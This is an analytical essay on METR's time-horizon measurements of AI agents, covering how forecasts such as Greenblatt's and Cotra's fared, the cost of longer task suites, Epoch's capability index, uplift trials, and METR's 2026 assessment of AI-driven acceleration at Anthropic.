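People usually care about time horizons because they want to know when AI will replace programmers, automate research or do most office work. To predict when such an event will happen, they have to choose a horizon, in hours, to represent it.

METR supports this step by noting that horizons seem to grow exponentially in other fields too, from different starting levels. If the pace is the same everywhere, a field with shorter horizons is some number of doublings behind. On visual computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, the lag would be 19 to 24 months at the recent pace. The levels can differ greatly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on software tasks was around two hours.

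Witkin objects that even the software tasks are too artificial to represent real software work. A program can grade every task, the environment changes only when the agent changes it, and a single mistake seldom does lasting damage. Kwa and colleagues rated how messy the tasks were on features like these, and no model in their 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's headline result.

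METR accepts most of the description. It cautions on its page of estimates that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Its defense is that success rose about as much on messy tasks as on clean ones. This answers an objection to the trend but doesn't establish how many hours of horizon an employer would need.

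*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) tries to measure the gap using data from inside two AI companies. For the same models, 80% horizons estimated from a general capability index were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If the ratio were constant, horizons on real work would trail by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and no fixed correction will make the forecast accurate.

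There are three reasons to be cautious about the factor of 33. The benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil as stated, which Naam lists among the objections. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter. Finally, a few months is a short record for a claim about pace.

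Other tests still support the direction of Naam's result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's November update. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

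Another objection is that doubling the horizon probably doesn't mean doubling capability. Opus 4.6's horizon on TH1.1 was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability in two and a half months than all earlier AI research combined, which hardly anyone believes. More likely, the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours. The same plot can therefore be described as steady or exponential improvement, and its steepness can't show that AI is "improving exponentially" in any general sense.

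This is a problem for a forecaster only if the outcome depends on capability in general. Predicting when AI will transform research requires a view on how capability relates to hours, unlike predicting when models will do half of all 167-hour software tasks, because an extra doubling might be very useful at one point on the scale and negligible at another. Kwa similarly argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need human help half as often, but each failure is likely to be more complex and take longer to fix.

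The required success rate can matter as much as the task length. For a model with a slope of 0.6, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon tenfold and delays reaching a target horizon by a year at the recent pace. Greenblatt used an 80% horizon of one month as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially, and added a separate allowance for what the benchmark leaves out. Greenblatt's median guess was about two more years until AI fully automated research engineering, and perhaps three to eighteen months after that for the rest of AI research. Those allowances are judgements, but leaving them out would mean assuming that no extra time is needed.

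### How two forecasts turned out

Greenblatt thought at the start of 2025 that very fast progress was plausible, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by about August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was giving too much weight to one release.

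Whether progress looks faster than Greenblatt expected depends on which estimate of GPT-5's horizon the forecast starts from. At 170 days per doubling, the original estimate grows to 15.5 hours by METR's update in November 2026, which is 0.8 doublings below the reported 27 hours. METR's revised estimate of 214 minutes, measured on TH1.1, grows to 24 hours, which is close to the reported figure. The two calculations differ only in the tasks used to estimate GPT-5's horizon.

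The forecast for 80% horizons has held up less well. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of reaching one month by the start of 2028, because it would take a doubling every 96 days. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. Reaching the target from there would take a doubling every 110 days, the pace METR reported in November for 50% horizons, so the current trend would be enough. By the time of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt had raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, slightly higher than before the disappointment of 2025.

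Cotra made a more exact prediction in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, reaching 15 hours implies a doubling time of roughly 8 months, 24 hours implies 5.7 months, and 40 hours implies 4.3 months.

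Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that by the end of the year agents would have horizons of over 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite, and she no longer found it very plausible that they would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. A later post that year on Planned Obsolescence repeated that the January forecast had seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

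Then, with a few weeks of the year left, METR reported 27 hours. If that figure is taken at face value, the January median was off by an eighth and the March revision was too high by a factor of nearly four. That would suggest Cotra had overreacted to a single noisy estimate.

The change of suite makes that conclusion unreliable. TH2's trend has a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If it passes through 27 hours in November 2026, it passes through 2.7 hours in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. That model's estimated time horizon on the older suites was about five hours. The new tasks therefore seem to be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, enough to roughly halve the measured time horizon. If the same conversion holds today, 27 hours on TH2 would be about 53 hours on TH1.1, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile in January and about half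 the figure in March. The conversion is rough because the estimate for Opus 4.5 is uncertain by a factor of two.

As far as TH2 can show, Cotra's revised forecast was right about how fast time horizons were growing. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December takes three doublings in just under 11 months, or one every 3.5 months. METR's estimate on the new tasks is one every 3.6 months. The forecast may have been wrong mainly about the level, which depends on the tasks.

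Cotra anticipated this problem in her January post. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, that these would somewhat change the mix of tasks, and that she wasn't "thinking too hard about that now". A forecast question can avoid most of this problem by naming a reference model. For example, "What will be the ratio of the longest horizon to Opus 4.5's, with both models tested on the same tasks?" still has a clear answer after the task suite changes, provided that METR runs Opus 4.5 on the new tasks.

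## Raising the ceiling: longer tasks, linked scales and other evidence

Naming a reference model keeps a forecast question clear when the task suite changes, but METR still needs tasks that the best models fail. Those tasks must now be very long, which makes them slow and expensive to produce. So METR and others have also tried combining several tests into one scale and measuring things other than task length, such as how much faster people work with AI.

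### What long tasks cost

The simplified version of TH1.1 used earlier has ten independent task families for every 2.72-fold increase in task length, up to 30 hours. With that suite, the 95% interval for a model with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 extends by a factor of about 6 in each direction. If METR added tasks at the same density up to 300 hours, the factor would fall to 2.7, close to the 2.6 that the 30-hour suite gives for a model with a two-hour horizon.

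This would take only 23 new tasks, one per family. But their average length would be about 117 hours, so a single attempt at each would take skilled people 2,700 hours. About half of METR's baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench failed. At that rate, getting two successes per task would take about four attempts at each, or 10,800 hours in total if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. That is more than five working years and would cost about $1.6 million at $150 an hour. METR would also have to write the tasks and their scoring programs.

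Human baselines also take a long time to collect. A 300-hour baseline is seven and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. If the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 40% during those weeks. Raising the ceiling tenfold makes room for 3.3 doublings, or one year of progress at that pace. The next tenfold increase, to 3,000 hours, would need baselines ten times as long.

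Estimates are much cheaper, and METR already relied on them for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, it uses an estimate when nobody tried the task or everybody who tried it failed. A task that everyone failed may well be longer than its designers thought, so its estimate could be too low, although the longest recorded times are more often too high.

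METR has checked the accuracy of its time estimates only on tasks that people later completed, few of which were long. It could time people on a sample of the new tasks and look for an error shared by all the estimates. But if estimates and baselines were as noisy as on the older tasks, one successful attempt at each of six tasks would measure the shared error only to within a factor of nearly 3. One successful attempt at each of the 23 tasks would narrow that to a factor of 1.7, but would take thousands of hours.

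### METR's November 2026 update

METR published results from TH2 on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues used the tasks to test public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The longest 50% horizon on the new tasks with checkable answers was 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

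TH2 thus gives a figure in the range where METR considered TH1.1 unreliable, but the figure is still likely to be rough. On the imagined 300-hour suite, an estimate of 27 hours would have a 95% interval from about 10 to 72 hours. That interval accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for any error shared across the estimated human times.

Comparing models directly with people avoids part of this problem. If both work on the same optimization problem under the same limits, METR can see which produces the better solution without knowing how long the task takes. The result doesn't give a horizon, though, because a model that beats everyone on an eight-hour problem might not beat them on an 80-hour one.

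The change of suite can also make progress look slower than it is, because TH2's tasks are probably harder for models than TH1.1's. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on TH1.1 with the 27 hours on TH2 a year later gives a doubling time of 5.1 months, longer than METR's 3.6. Estimating a trend across both suites requires results on both for some models.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. These plots can show whether, across the new range, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, or whether difficulty levels off somewhere, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics, which matter more for TH2 than they did for a suite full of one-hour tasks.

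### Work that no program can score

A scoring program can check whether a repaired program passes its tests, but not whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If developers improve models mostly on checkable work, a suite of checkable tasks will overstate progress on everything else.

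METR addresses this directly with two tests of judgment, in which models design evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short.

The finding that none of the models' evaluations was useful is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't distinguish between the models. It also doesn't rule out occasional success. If the staff had judged 20 evaluations, a model that produces a useful one 14% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing none. Grading evaluations for partial merit would show improvement sooner than judging them only as useful or not useful.

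Tests scored by people also have a ceiling, because graders disagree. If two graders' scores for the same arguments have a correlation of 0.5, a model that scored every argument at its true quality would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one grader's scores. Averaging scores from more graders raises that limit, but each grader has to read every argument.

Epoch AI's tests also show a gap between performance on checkable tasks and on real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, but both were among the six models that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's study.

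### Joining tests into one scale

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It's meant to remain usable after any one of them has saturated. Epoch uses item response theory in the usual way, estimating difficulty and capability together instead of fixing difficulty in advance as METR does. In its logistic form, the model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

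Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model doesn't need results on every benchmark. Epoch AI requires at least four, and models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place easy and hard ones on the same scale.

How well this works depends on which models have taken both tests. Suppose an easy test and a hard test each have 100 questions and a slope of 1, and only one model has taken both. It scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 1.99 and −1.99, so the hard test is 3.98 units more difficult. One more wrong answer on the easy test would reduce that difference only to 3.89.

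Now suppose the connecting model is much stronger and scores 99% on the easy test and 73% on the hard one. The estimated gap is 3.6 units. One more wrong answer on the easy test would reduce it to 2.9, and one more right answer would leave no finite estimate, because a perfect score is compatible with any sufficiently easy test. Any error in the gap carries over to every comparison between a model that has taken only the easy test and one that has taken only the hard test. If an analyst converts the scale to hours with a slope of 0.6, the change from 3.6 to 2.9 units alters the ratio of two such models' horizons by a factor of 3.2.

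The best models of late 2026 are therefore poorly suited to linking TH1.1 and TH2, because they pass almost everything on the older suite. Opus 4.5 would be better, since it should have plenty of passes and failures on both. Kinniment and colleagues have their own index, labelled MCI, and describe its modelling method in an appendix to the update. METR has an advantage in building such an index because it runs its own tests, so it can test an older model on a new suite when it needs to link the two suites.

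Joining tests also requires assuming that one number can describe a model's capability. According to Epoch AI, a specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Its example is a model whose mathematics results are typical of an ECI of 160, but whose general ECI is only 155. If models like that were the main link between a mathematics test and a programming test, the programming test would look harder than it is. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. This can reveal tests that don't belong on the same scale.

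### Predicting a horizon from the index

ECI points have no natural size. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and there is no maximum. To convert points into hours, an analyst needs models with both an ECI and a measured horizon. Three of them are enough to show how fragile the conversion can be:

| Model | ECI (90% interval) | Horizon on TH1 |
|---|---|---|
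| o1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 (set by definition) | 138 minutes |

The predicted horizon for a hypothetical model with an ECI of 160 depends on the data used to fit the line, even when the model's own test results stay the same. A line through o3 and GPT-5 implies that the horizon doubles every 5.3 ECI points, which gives a prediction of 8.5 hours. Adding o1 to the fit shortens the doubling to about 4 points and raises the prediction to 14 hours. Fitting only o3 and GPT-5, but with their TH1.1 horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, gives 25 hours.

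Published predictions use more models, which makes them more stable. Donahue used 19 to predict Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. But a line extended beyond the data still depends heavily on the few models at its upper end. Their horizons are the least certain, and errors in them carry over into the prediction for the next model. The index adds smaller errors of its own. At 4 index points per doubling of the horizon, the interval on o3's index score alone corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in each direction.

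Naam cites a reconstruction of METR's horizons from ECI scores that put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. In November, METR's longest 50% horizon on TH2 was 27 hours. If the model that reached it had a slope between 0.6 and 0.85, like Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon was only 2.7 to 5.3 hours. The reconstructed horizon was therefore five to ten times as long as this estimate, and TH2's harder tasks probably explain only about a factor of two.

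This bears on Naam's claim that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI estimated a horizon of about 12 minutes for its own internal work, and the reconstructed horizon was 133 times as long. Using the range of 2.7 to 5.3 hours instead would reduce the gap to a factor of 13 to 26. That is still large, but much of the original gap came from extending the index rather than from a difference between METR's tasks and real work.

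Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best ECI among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to statements such as "progress became 2.3 times as fast" because the units of AI capability measures, unlike degrees Celsius, aren't constant in size. An ECI increase from 130 to 140 may represent a bigger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150.

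The mathematics supports this objection. An analyst could replace every value of C with its exponential and adjust the formula so that the predicted scores stayed the same. Steady growth on the old scale would then become accelerating growth on the new one. The data therefore support the order of the models, but the spacing between them comes from the logistic formula. Human time at least has units that mean something outside the test, which is a good reason to keep building long tasks.

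Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index's uncertainty. Its new Bayesian method gives better-justified ranges and lets an analyst compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The fit produces many plausible sets of values for all the models at once, so the analyst can count how often one model ranks above another. As in a paired bootstrap, errors that two models share cancel out.

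### How much faster people work

Neither a horizon nor an index measures how much AI helps the people who use it. A model with a 12-hour horizon could save its users little time if they had to check all its work, while one with a short horizon could save them a lot if it answered small questions all day.

A randomized trial directly measures how much AI speeds people up. Researchers decide by chance which tasks people may do with AI, then compare the times. If 200 tasks are split evenly between the two conditions, and the times, adjusted for task length, vary as much as METR's baselines, the standard error of the log of the speed-up is 2 × 0.78/√200, or 0.11. A measured speed-up of 1.5 would then have a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 1.9. That is narrower than the interval for most horizons, and the trial needs no estimate of how long each task should take.

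But a trial reflects the models, people and tasks of one period. METR's 2025 trial found no significant speed-up from AI, but developers have usually released a better model by the time a trial is finished. Trials also become harder to run as people come to depend on AI, because participants may hold back the tasks they least want to do without it. The trial then leaves out the work where AI helps most. By February 2026, METR was considering other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

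Asking people how much time they save is quicker but less reliable. In a system card discussed in a LessWrong thread started by wunan, heavy users of a model reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. One commenter didn't believe these figures, because METR's trial had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's staff survey, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

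Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up coding doesn't give the speed-up for a whole project. Suppose people spend half their time on work other than coding, and the project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. No further improvement in coding can raise it above 2. The limit is higher if AI-written code can replace some of the other work, for example by making it easy to try several designs. A post by Kwa on Anthropic's researchers led to a discussion of this limit, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the post's modelling assumptions.

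### Inside Anthropic

METR's broader assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

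The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval excludes the lower part of that range because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. It leaves out the choice of analysis, just as a time horizon's interval leaves out the choice of curve.

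The estimate also depended on which models were included. It fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. According to Mowshowitz, including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. With public models alone, the data could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with growth otherwise unchanged.

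METR's horizons for public models show no comparable speed-up. On TH1.1, the trend since 2024 had a doubling time of 89 days. If the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 and log-horizons rose linearly with the index, the doubling time would now be about 47 days, but METR reported 3.6 months (about 110 days). This doesn't refute the assessment, because the horizons come from public models by several developers and from two different suites, and a trend that includes models from before October 2025 would mix the old pace with the new. But a forecaster shouldn't halve METR's 3.6 months because of the assessment, since that figure may already include part of any speed-up.

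Unlike a horizon, the assessment can also examine causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it is much less certain, and METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of the company working without AI, and it lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

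The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The public index can't confirm or rule this out, since 1.9 is just below 2 and its interval extends well to either side. The policy also counts acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, so Anthropic could meet the threshold even if the measured figure stayed below 2.

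Most of the evidence still concerns tasks with clear answers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no access to external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to rule out an acceleration there.
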